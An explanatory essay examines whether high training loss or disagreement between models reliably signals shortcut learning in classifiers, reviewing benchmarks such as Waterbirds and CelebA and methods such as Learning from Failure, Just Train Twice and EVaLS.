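# Whether high training loss or model disagreement reveals shortcut learning

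## Training loss, shortcuts and the inference in question

Shortcut learning happens when a model solves its training task using a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where the model is meant to be used. A network trained on photographs of cows in pastures may respond mostly to the grass, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Ordinary test scores rarely expose this, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. Researchers have therefore looked for other warning signs, and two are widely used: high training loss on particular examples, and disagreement between models about the same example. Many methods treat one or the other as evidence that a model has learned a shortcut that fails on those examples, but both signs also have other causes.

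A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of labels, and predicts the label with the highest probability. Each training example has a recorded label, and a loss function computes a number, the loss, that grows as the model's probability for that label falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. This is usually called empirical risk minimization (ERM). One pass over the training set is an epoch.

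Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains that this loss comes from looking for the model under which the recorded labels are most probable. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. In a task with two labels, the model misclassifies an example when p is below 0.5, or equivalently when the loss is above 0.693, so misclassified examples and high-loss examples are largely the same.

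Averaging the loss over examples matters more than the formula used to compute it. Suppose a model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 95% of the training examples and 0.1 on the other 5%. The average loss is 0.215 and the accuracy is 95%, but neither figure shows whether the examples in the 5% have anything in common.

### Waterbirds and the other benchmarks

In the standard test case they do. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the photographs in an existing collection, CUB, and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. The background is either water or forest, and in the training set about 95% of each kind of bird stand in front of the matching one. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation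 Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the counts:

| Group | Training images | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | aligned |
| Landbird on water | 184 | conflicting |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | conflicting |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | aligned |

The bird is the core feature, which the classifier is meant to use, and the background is the shortcut feature. An example is aligned when the shortcut feature points to its correct label and conflicting when it points to a wrong one. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting". The training set has 4,555 aligned images and 240 conflicting ones, so a classifier that used only the background would score 95.0% on it.

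A group label records the class and the shortcut feature together, as in "waterbird on land". Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. On test images, it reached 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. The network must therefore have memorized some of the conflicting training images, meaning that it fitted them individually without learning a rule that carries over to others.

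Three more datasets come up often. In Colored MNIST, the task is to read tinted handwritten digits, and the shortcut is colour, which predicts the digit in most training images. In CelebA, as Sagawa and colleagues use it, the task is to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which the people who wrote the sentences tended to use for contradictions.

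The idea of a shortcut feature is less settled than the benchmarks suggest. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, from availability, how easily a model can extract it, and defines the shortcut as the more available and less predictive feature. That definition fits Waterbirds but not a common two-colour version of Colored MNIST, where colour matches the training label 85% of the time and digit shape only 75%, according to *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022). Colour is the shortcut there because it matches the label only 10% of the time at test. The definition therefore has to refer to the intended conditions of use, not only to how well a feature predicts the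 training labels.

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) reserves the term for attributes that a model actually uses. Separating a feature from a model's use of it is clearer, because the dispute depends on that difference.

### Two inferences from one number

People often take a high loss to show both that the example conflicts with a shortcut and that the model relies on one. Shortcut reliance is the extent to which a trained model's predictions change when only the shortcut feature changes, for instance when a forest replaces the lake behind the same bird. The 56 waterbirds on land conflict with the background by construction, before any network is trained on them, but whether a network uses the background can differ from one network to the next.

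Either conclusion can be right while the other is wrong. For example, a photograph of a waterbird on land may be so blurred that the bird is barely visible. The photograph conflicts with the shortcut, but a model that did not use the background would also have a high loss on it.

Conversely, a model can rely completely on a shortcut and have no high-loss training examples. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Location predicted the label of every training image, so the shortcut caused no errors in training. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would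 all have fitted the training data.

Text classifiers also don't always use the features that predict labels in their training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report that the odds of a contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but note that this alone does not show that a model trained on the dataset uses the word. They had a language model edit such features out of the sentences while preserving the meaning, then measured how the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten candidate features, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on six.

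Researchers still commonly infer conflict from high loss. *HSFM* (2026) selects the highest-loss examples in each class and trains to reduce their loss, on the grounds that minority groups often have higher losses. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) collects the training examples that a first model misclassifies, called the error set, and gives them extra weight when training a second model. Precision and recall measure how well such a set identifies conflicting examples. Precision is the share of examples in the set that are conflicting, and recall is the share of all conflicting examples that the set includes. An error set of 480 Waterbirds images that included all 240 conflicting ones would have 100% recall and 50% precision.

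How much precision matters depends on the purpose. A method that only reweights the data can tolerate many false alarms. But someone who wants to use a list of high-loss examples to show that a model relies on the background must first rule out the ordinary explanations for high loss.

### Other causes of a high loss

There are at least five of these.

- Faint or unusual core features. A small, half-hidden or oddly posed bird gives the model little to go on, so the probability spreads over the labels. This is intrinsic difficulty, and whole classes can have it. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has equally many small photographs in each of ten classes. The networks recognised 89% of the cats, against an average of 95%.
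- Ambiguity. The input supports two labels about equally, and the model divides the probability between them. One CIFAR-10 image with the label "frog" gets 0.4974 for frog and 0.4875 for deer in the same study, which makes its loss 0.698 even though the prediction is correct.
- Label noise. The model gives a high probability to the true label, but the record holds a wrong one, and the loss depends on the record. A waterbird on a lake with the recorded label "landbird" gets a high loss from a network that uses the background and equally from one that uses the bird.
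- A rare class. Leaning towards the common label in doubtful cases lowers the average loss, at the expense of the rare label. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set, and Liu and colleagues found waterbirds on water in their error set 2.4 times as often as in the training set at large, although those images are aligned.
- Underfitting. A model with too little training or capacity has not learned patterns that the data support, whether core or shortcut. A ten-class model that has learned nothing gives every label a probability of 0.1, and so gives every example a loss of 2.303.

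Even the standard benchmark, Waterbirds, may contain label noise. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an error rate of about 4% in the species labels of CUB, the source of the Waterbirds photographs. At that rate, about 190 of the 4,795 training images would have the wrong species label, not far short of the 240 conflicting images. The error rate for the waterbird and landbird labels is presumably much lower, since a gull labelled as another species of gull is still a waterbird. The problem is worse in datasets where such mistakes do change the class label. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, argue that selecting examples by high loss will systematically pick up mislabelled examples along with the conflicting ones. They consider the method fragile on clean data as well, because which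 examples have a high loss depends on the model and how its training proceeds.

The causes are hard to separate partly because researchers have grouped them together. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, say that "hardness" is poorly defined in the literature. They sort hard examples into mislabelled ones, outliers that fall outside the data distribution, and atypical ones that are rare but valid. Their scheme has no separate category for examples that conflict with a shortcut. A waterbird on land would presumably count as atypical, as would a bird photographed from a strange angle, and both can have the same loss. Examining the model's internal features does not necessarily separate the causes either. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns that a bias pattern estimated from one model's features may mix the shortcut with noise and ordinary variation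 in content.

### Disagreement between models

Measuring disagreement requires more than one model. In its simplest form, disagreement is the share of model pairs that predict different labels for the same input, which *Data-Driven Logistic Regression Ensembles With Applications in Genomics* (2021) describes for groups of classifiers. Suppose three of five models predict "waterbird" for a photograph and two predict "landbird". Six of the ten model pairs differ, so the disagreement is 0.6. For a whole dataset, *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) uses the probability that two independently trained models differ on a randomly drawn input.

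Disagreement can be calculated without labels, so it works on unlabelled data, and a wrong label does not directly raise it as it would raise the loss. Most other causes of high loss can also cause disagreement. Separately trained models can differ on a blurred or ambiguous image, and half-trained ones may differ on almost anything. Five models that all used only the background, however, would make the same wrong prediction for every waterbird on land, and so would not disagree.

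### Why people want such signals

The direct way to counter shortcut learning requires labeling the group of every training example. With these labels, a method called group DRO can minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues used it to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 86.0%, but only when they also stopped training early. To supply these labels for CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic", annotators have to mark every identity that a comment mentions.

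Annotators can only mark a feature that somebody already suspects, which is arguably a bigger problem than the cost of annotation. Lin and colleagues observe that people may not know the spurious features in advance, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) adds that in many real datasets nobody knows how the groups came about. Just Train Twice only partly avoids this problem, since Liu and colleagues still tune it on a small validation set with group labels. Training already produces the losses, and measuring disagreement takes only a few extra training runs. Both are attractive because they might point to a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

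Whether high loss or disagreement can reveal a shortcut depends on what one assumes in place of group labels, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how much those assumptions vary between methods. Nam and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, assume that networks learn an easy shortcut before the core feature, so the examples with high loss early in training are largely those where the two conflict. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) relies on a different assumption, that when several rules fit the training data equally well, models pushed towards different rules will disagree on examples where the shortcut and the core feature predict different labels, and so reveal both. Lin and colleagues hold that inputs and labels alone can never determine which feature is the shortcut, because the same data could have come from a process in which the two had swapped roles.

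## The case for reading high loss as a sign of shortcut learning

The case for reading high loss as a sign of shortcut learning is that networks learn easier features first. Suppose a network is trained on coloured digits, where colour predicts the digit in 99% of the images and is easier to learn than shape. Within a few epochs, the network learns to use colour and classifies those images correctly. In the other 1%, colour points to the wrong digit, so their loss stays high until the network learns shape or memorizes them. Before then, someone can use the losses to pick out these images without group labels.

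Cross-entropy adds to the delay. A classifier converts a score for each label into a probability, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, where p is that label's probability. The size of this derivative, 1 − p, measures how strongly an example pulls on the model in an update. An untrained ten-class network gives each label a probability of about 0.1, so in a batch of 100 images, the 99 aligned ones have a combined pull of about 89.1 and the one conflicting image has a pull of about 0.9. Early updates therefore strengthen the response to colour, even though this raises the loss on the conflicting image. The two pulls become equal only when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the aligned images and 0.01 on the conflicting image.

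This calculation works only if colour is easier to learn than shape. Shape also predicts the label of the aligned images, so if it were easier, the network would learn shape from the same 99 images.

Nam and colleagues saw the expected sequence in their training runs. The loss on aligned images quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only later.

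Conflicting images might also be harder for other reasons. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, avoided that problem by planting a shortcut in text. They attached a number code to 30% of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI, and the code matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the run. They then tested the language model BERT on two sets of sentence pairs that differed only in the code, which was always right in the first set and always wrong in the second. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on the first set and almost 0% on the second, a difference that the difficulty of the sentences can't explain.

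Not every shortcut has to appear early, though. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* treats early-emerging shortcuts as a specific class and limits much of its analysis to them.

### Swapping the target and the shortcut

Nam and colleagues tested whether ease of learning matters by training networks on the same kind of biased data but swapping the target and the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, 99% of the images had the colour paired with their digit. One network had to name the digit, with colour as the shortcut, and another the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each kind of object usually comes with one kind of image corruption, such as fog or pixelation. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data, where the two features are unrelated.

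| Target | Shortcut | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

A classifier that used only colour would name the digit correctly in 10% of the balanced images. The network that scored 50.34% was right on 44.83% of the conflicting test images, so it had also learned something about shape.

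The losses followed the same pattern. When the digit was the target, conflicting images had a much higher training loss than aligned ones, especially early on. When colour was the target, the gap almost vanished. The correlation was equally strong both times, so a correlation in the data does not give conflicting examples a high loss unless the network also learns the shortcut. This is good evidence that, when someone already knows which examples conflict with a feature, a large and lasting loss gap between them and the aligned examples suggests that the model relies on that feature.

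People who use high loss to find unknown shortcuts have to infer from an example's high loss that it conflicts with a shortcut. Nam and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that inference, because they built the conflicting images themselves and knew which they were. They also compare their loss curves with earlier work showing that networks learn randomly mislabelled examples late. The comparison supports their account of the order of learning, but it also means that an example learned late may either conflict with a shortcut or have a wrong label.

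The use of "easier" is also somewhat circular. Nam and colleagues call a shortcut "malignant" if it lowers accuracy on balanced data, and they infer from that drop that the shortcut was easier to learn than the target. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, say that the field still lacks a theoretical definition of ease of learning.

Nam and colleagues tried to vary directly how easy the shortcut was to learn, with mixed results. Changing the amount of random variation in the colours hardly affected balanced accuracy, which stayed between 49.66% and 50.97% over four levels. Making the corruptions more severe, and so easier to recognise, lowered accuracy on objects from 35.37% to 22.72%. But severe corruption also obscures the object, so the drop could come from a harder core feature or an easier shortcut.

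### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure, the method Nam and colleagues built on these observations, trains two networks together on the same batches. The first is meant to be as biased as possible. Its losses help determine how much each example counts in training the second, which is the one people would use.

To bias the first network, Nam and colleagues replace cross-entropy with generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labeled class and q is above 0 and at most 1. They set q to 0.7. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary loss, −ln(p). The gradient of the generalized loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. This multiplier is near 1 for examples the network already gets right with confidence and small for examples it gets wrong, so training keeps reinforcing whatever rule the network found first.

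The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but the method multiplies each example's loss by a relative difficulty score:

W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the example's cross-entropy losses under the biased network and the second network, respectively. The following illustration uses invented probabilities for one aligned and one conflicting image early in training.

| Quantity | Aligned image | Conflicting image |
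|---|---|---|
| Biased network's probability for the correct label | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pull under ordinary cross-entropy, 1 − p | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Multiplier, p^0.7 | 0.929 | 0.200 |
| Pull under generalized cross-entropy | 0.093 | 0.180 |
| L₁ | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Second network's probability for the correct label | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L₂ | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Relative difficulty score, W | 0.17 | 0.82 |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, the conflicting image would affect the biased network's training nine times as much as the aligned one. Generalized cross-entropy reduces that to about twice as much, which is too little to matter when there are 99 aligned images for every conflicting one. The conflicting image then gets almost five times the weight of the aligned one in training the second network.

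Dividing by the sum of the two losses partly keeps examples that are simply hard from scoring high. If both networks give an image's label a probability of 0.1, the image scores 0.5, which is well below the conflicting image's 0.82 but still about three times the aligned image's score. This protection disappears if the second network memorizes the image, because L₂ then falls towards zero and the score rises towards 1.

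In practice the method uses a moving average of the losses, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that it also divides each loss by the largest in its class. They think these steps distort the weights and propose a simpler weighting without them.

Learning from Failure raised balanced accuracy on Colored MNIST from 50.34% to 74.01% when 99% of the training images were aligned. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 71.33%. On CelebA, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on conflicting faces from 52.52% to 81.24%, while group DRO reached 83.40%.

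The gains depend heavily on biasing the first network. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 49.90%, no better than without the method. An ordinary network learns some shape along with colour, so its losses separate the two kinds of image less well. The deliberately biased network did little better than chance on conflicting images. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the losses of a network trained to exaggerate the first rule it learns than about the losses from ordinary training.

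Another of their results fits the explanation less well. They collected a dataset of six actions, called BAR, in which the training images show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images show it elsewhere. Learning from Failure raised test accuracy from 51.85% to 62.98%. But workers had sorted the images in atypical places into the test set, so the method should have had almost no conflicting training images to give extra weight to. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to training on relatively hard examples. That may well be right, but if so, a method can improve accuracy by giving high-loss examples more weight even when few of them conflict with the shortcut.

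The method can also do harm when conflicting examples are common. Vandenhirtz and colleagues retested it on Colored MNIST with different shares of conflicting images:

| Conflicting share of training images | Plain training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.92% | 70.18% |
| 10% | 91.24% | 81.99% |
| 2% | 73.28% | 76.97% |
| 0.5% | 43.70% | 60.42% |

They conclude that the shortcut is probably no longer the easier thing to learn when 10% or 20% of examples conflict with it. A user who doesn't know the shortcut doesn't know that percentage either, and so can't tell in advance whether the method will help.

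### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues dropped the deliberate biasing and the paired training. Just Train Twice has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, T, and collect its error set, the training examples it misclassifies.
2. Train a new model from scratch on the full training set, with each example in the error set repeated λ times per epoch.

Stopping the first model early matters because a model that has memorized the training data has an empty error set. With λ = 1, the second stage is ordinary training.

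Liu and colleagues compared the method with plain training, Learning from Failure, group DRO and CVaR DRO. At each step, CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. Only group DRO uses group labels for the training examples.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
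| Plain training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Plain training does better on Waterbirds here than the 60.0% Sagawa and colleagues reported, presumably because Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including plain training, for worst-group accuracy.

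On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between plain training and group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it looks, because Liu and colleagues found that simply balancing the two labels did about as well there as group DRO.

The error set on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these images made up less than a fifth of the set. Reweighting can work despite low precision. Kumar used a different signal and flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there were conflicting ones, yet retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. A good final model is therefore weak evidence that most of the flagged examples were conflicting.

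The comparison with CVaR DRO suggests that high loss is more informative at some points in training than at others. CVaR DRO keeps updating its selection of high-loss examples, and on Waterbirds that selection alternated between the worst group and the others. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set of Just Train Twice every 10 or 20 epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs. Once the second model has started to correct for the shortcut, its errors no longer show what the first model relied on.

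Other methods also show a link between training behaviour and conflicting examples. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tested scores for choosing a smaller training set. Most scores from the learning process helped detect conflicting examples. Scores based on an example's position among a model's internal features were close to random on three datasets, including CivilComments.

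### Small and briefly trained language models

Researchers in language processing had used the same idea before Just Train Twice. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) collected examples that a model learned and then got wrong later in training, and trained a pretrained model further on them. This improved results on three test sets designed to expose shortcuts.

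Utama and colleagues made a biased model by training a copy of BERT for several epochs on a small random sample, about 2,000 sentence pairs in the case of MultiNLI. They then ran it on the rest of the training set. In one version of the method, they weighted each remaining example by 1 minus the probability that the biased model gave to the correct label. They evaluated a model trained with these weights on HANS, a test set in which two sentences share most of their words but one often doesn't follow from the other. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6%. A version that used advance knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut reached 69.2%, so not knowing the shortcut made little difference in this case.

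Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, restricted the size of the model instead. Their weak learner had 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model. They took 1,000 MultiNLI training examples that the weak learner got wrong with high confidence and sorted them by hand. It had wrongly predicted a contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation word in the second sentence. In another 51%, it had wrongly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and most of those pairs shared at least five words. Altogether, 86% of the errors fitted one of two known shortcuts.

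This is some of the most direct evidence because it starts from high-loss examples and examines what they are. Picking only confident errors probably helped by leaving out most faint or ambiguous examples, though it would not remove mislabelled ones. The 86% would be more informative alongside the share of all sentence pairs that contain a negation or share five words. But a separate test, HANS, confirms that the small model relied on word overlap. The model was right 99.80% of the time when the overlap rule gave the right answer and 0.44% of the time when it didn't.

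Sanh and colleagues then trained the main model with the small model's scores added to its own, so that examples the small model already got right had little effect on the training. The main model's accuracy on the HANS pairs that break the overlap rule rose from 26.74% to 56.41%, but its accuracy on the pairs that follow the rule fell from 98.12% to 81.13%. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) also combines models of different capacity to deal with shallow patterns.

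### The objection from tuning

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for its training examples, but its users must choose T, λ, the learning rate and the strength of regularization. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and did the same for the methods they compared it with. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell sharply.

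| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All the figures tuned for average accuracy are below those for plain training (72.6% and 47.2%), but that comparison is not quite fair because plain training was tuned with group labels. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison on Waterbirds and found that the versions of Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure with the highest average validation accuracy did no better on the worst group than comparable plain training. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*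 (2024) likewise found that, without group-labelled validation data, many methods of this kind did worse than plain training on CelebA.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give two reasons why selecting a model by average validation accuracy picks the wrong one. First, the validation set usually contains the same shortcut as the training set, so a model that exploits the shortcut scores well. Second, a network that is unlearning a shortcut can temporarily get worse on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer while it improves on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong one. Average accuracy dips during that period, so a rule that stops training when validation accuracy falls would stop it then.

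The "Price of Unawareness" is the best worst-group accuracy among the candidate settings divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average accuracy. A value of 1 means that choosing a setting without group labels loses no worst-group accuracy. If we treat the accuracies tuned for the worst group as the best available, Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds results give about 1.4 for Just Train Twice and 1.8 for Learning from Failure.

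A small number of group labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. But even labelling 119 images requires somebody to know the shortcut. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues argue in *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) that methods that divide examples by training error need settings and stopping rules that depend on human annotation, which they were supposed to replace. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists Just Train Twice in a table of methods as requiring bias labels.

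High loss can pick out conflicting examples, and evidently did when training was stopped at a suitable time. But the objection weakens the case for using high loss to find a shortcut that nobody suspects, because without group labels it is hard to know which model's losses to look at, and when.

Several papers try to do without group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues train two models on different halves of the data, push each to imitate the other's confident mistakes, and choose the settings by the number of mistakes imitated. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) sorts validation examples by their true label and a biased model's prediction, then averages the accuracy over the resulting cells. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) scores models on clusters of validation images instead of true groups.

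Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues record every example's loss at every epoch, so they don't have to choose a stopping time. They split each class into two clusters by these loss histories, then repeat the examples in the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the smaller cluster had a clearly higher share of conflicting examples than the training set did. The method has no settings to tune, but it assumes that the smaller cluster is the conflicting one.

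### EVaLS

The most complete reply is a method that still uses loss as the signal but replaces group labels at every stage. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) calls this method Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS). A 2025 workshop version, *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, claims to remove group supervision fully from both training and model selection.

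EVaLS starts from an ordinary trained network and changes only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the labels. It works as follows:

1. Split the held-out validation data at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, compute each example's loss and take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest in each class.
3. Retrain the last layer on these examples.
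4. Use the trained network's predictions to divide the second part into two "environments" in which its outputs relate to the labels as differently as possible, and divide those again by class.
5. Repeat the retraining with different values of k and of the regularization strength, and keep the model with the best accuracy on its worst environment.

The low-loss examples serve as a proxy for the aligned group, and the high-loss examples for the conflicting group. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, Ghaznavi and colleagues found that the share of conflicting examples rose as they restricted the selection to examples with higher losses. They measured these losses on held-out data, which the network could not have memorized, so the evidence doesn't directly apply to the training losses of a fully trained model.

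How well high loss identifies conflicting images also depends on how common they are in the held-out data. In the Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water, so half of each class is conflicting. To estimate the effect, we can use the mean and spread of the network's scores, which Ghaznavi and colleagues report. In one of the two classes, where a score below zero is an error, conflicting images average 2.55 with a standard deviation of 6.97, and aligned images average 11.39 with a standard deviation of 4.75. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 36% of the conflicting images and 0.8% of the aligned ones are errors, so conflicting images make up 98% of the errors in the balanced set. If only 5% of the images were conflicting, as in the training set, they would still make up about 70% of the errors, but the share of errors that are false alarms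 would rise from about 2% to about 30%.

The worst-group accuracies are below. DFR, included for comparison, uses group labels to balance the data on which it retrains the last layer. EVaLS-GL is a version of EVaLS that uses true group labels to choose its settings. UrbanCars is a dataset of car photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a second object beside the car.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
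|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| EVaLS-GL | tuning | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| EVaLS | none | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| DFR | training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.1% |

EVaLS itself used no group labels, but it did better than Just Train Twice on all three datasets. The Waterbirds result is somewhat weaker evidence, because balancing the validation set required knowing the backgrounds. CelebA is the better test because its validation set was not balanced this way, and worst-group accuracy still rose from 47.4% to 85.3%. Taking equally many examples from each class may have contributed to that gain by making up for the rarity of blond hair.

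EVaLS's performance depends heavily on how it forms its environments. When Ghaznavi and colleagues formed them by separating the network's correct predictions from its errors, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 48.4%. They point out that errors can come from wrong labels or corrupted images, in which case selecting for accuracy on the errors favours the wrong model.

The EVaLS paper also leaves MultiNLI and CivilComments out of the method's scope. The inferred environments should contain different shares of examples that conflict with the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the shares differed by 16.6 percentage points in one class and 50.5 in the other. In the CivilComments class that has a minority group, they differed by 0.8 points. Measuring this difference requires group labels, so someone with a new dataset and no suspected shortcut can't use it to tell whether EVaLS applies.

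The best argument for the approach comes from a dataset with one known and one unknown shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues joined pictures of vehicles or animals to pictures of digits or clothes, and tinted the lower picture red or green. The model had to tell vehicles from animals, and the group labels covered only the choice between digits and clothes. When colour matched the class in 95% of images, worst-group accuracy was 36.8% with plain training, 42.7% with DFR, which balances the data using group labels, and 51.2% with EVaLS, which uses losses instead. DFR left the colour shortcut in place because it had no labels for colour, whereas the losses reflected both shortcuts.

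Even so, Ghaznavi and colleagues do not claim to identify the shortcut. They accept Lin and colleagues' argument that doing so is impossible without further information, and aim instead to make a trained model more robust to whatever shortcuts it has learned.

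## The case for reading disagreement as a sign of shortcut learning

If a shortcut predicts the label of every training example, a model that relies on it has no high-loss examples, so methods based on loss have nothing to select. Disagreement between models could still expose the shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would classify every training example correctly. They would disagree on a photograph of a cow in the desert, and the correct label for that one photograph would show which classifier to keep.

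Two classifiers that fit the training data well can disagree on only a small part of it. Wherever they predict different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so if each misclassifies at most 1% of the training examples, they can differ on at most 2%. Any larger disagreement must be on other data. When a shortcut has exceptions in the training set, however, even the small disagreement there is informative. On Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background and one that used only the bird would differ on exactly the 240 training images where background and bird conflict, and finding those images would not require labels.

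All this requires models that have learned different features. Researchers have tried to get them in three ways:

- training the same network several times with different random seeds, which gives an ordinary ensemble;
- training models with an explicit penalty for agreeing;
- comparing a deliberately biased or briefly trained model with a stronger one.

### Ordinary ensembles

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their random starting parameters and, usually, the random order of their training examples. An example is flagged when many pairs of members predict different labels for it, or when an entropy measure described below is high.

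Whether chance is enough seems to depend on how similar the features are in difficulty. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) placed two small pictures one above the other. The upper picture was the shortcut and the lower one was the core feature, and both matched the label in every training image. They then blanked out the upper picture and tested whether the network could still classify the image. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

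When the upper picture was much easier to learn than the lower one, accuracy was 50.48%, with a standard deviation of 2.64 points over four runs. When it was harder, accuracy was 98.30%, and again the runs hardly differed. The runs diverged only when the two pictures were similarly easy, with a mean accuracy of 68.78% and a standard deviation of 20.03 points. Murali and colleagues attribute that spread to the network learning different features under different random seeds.

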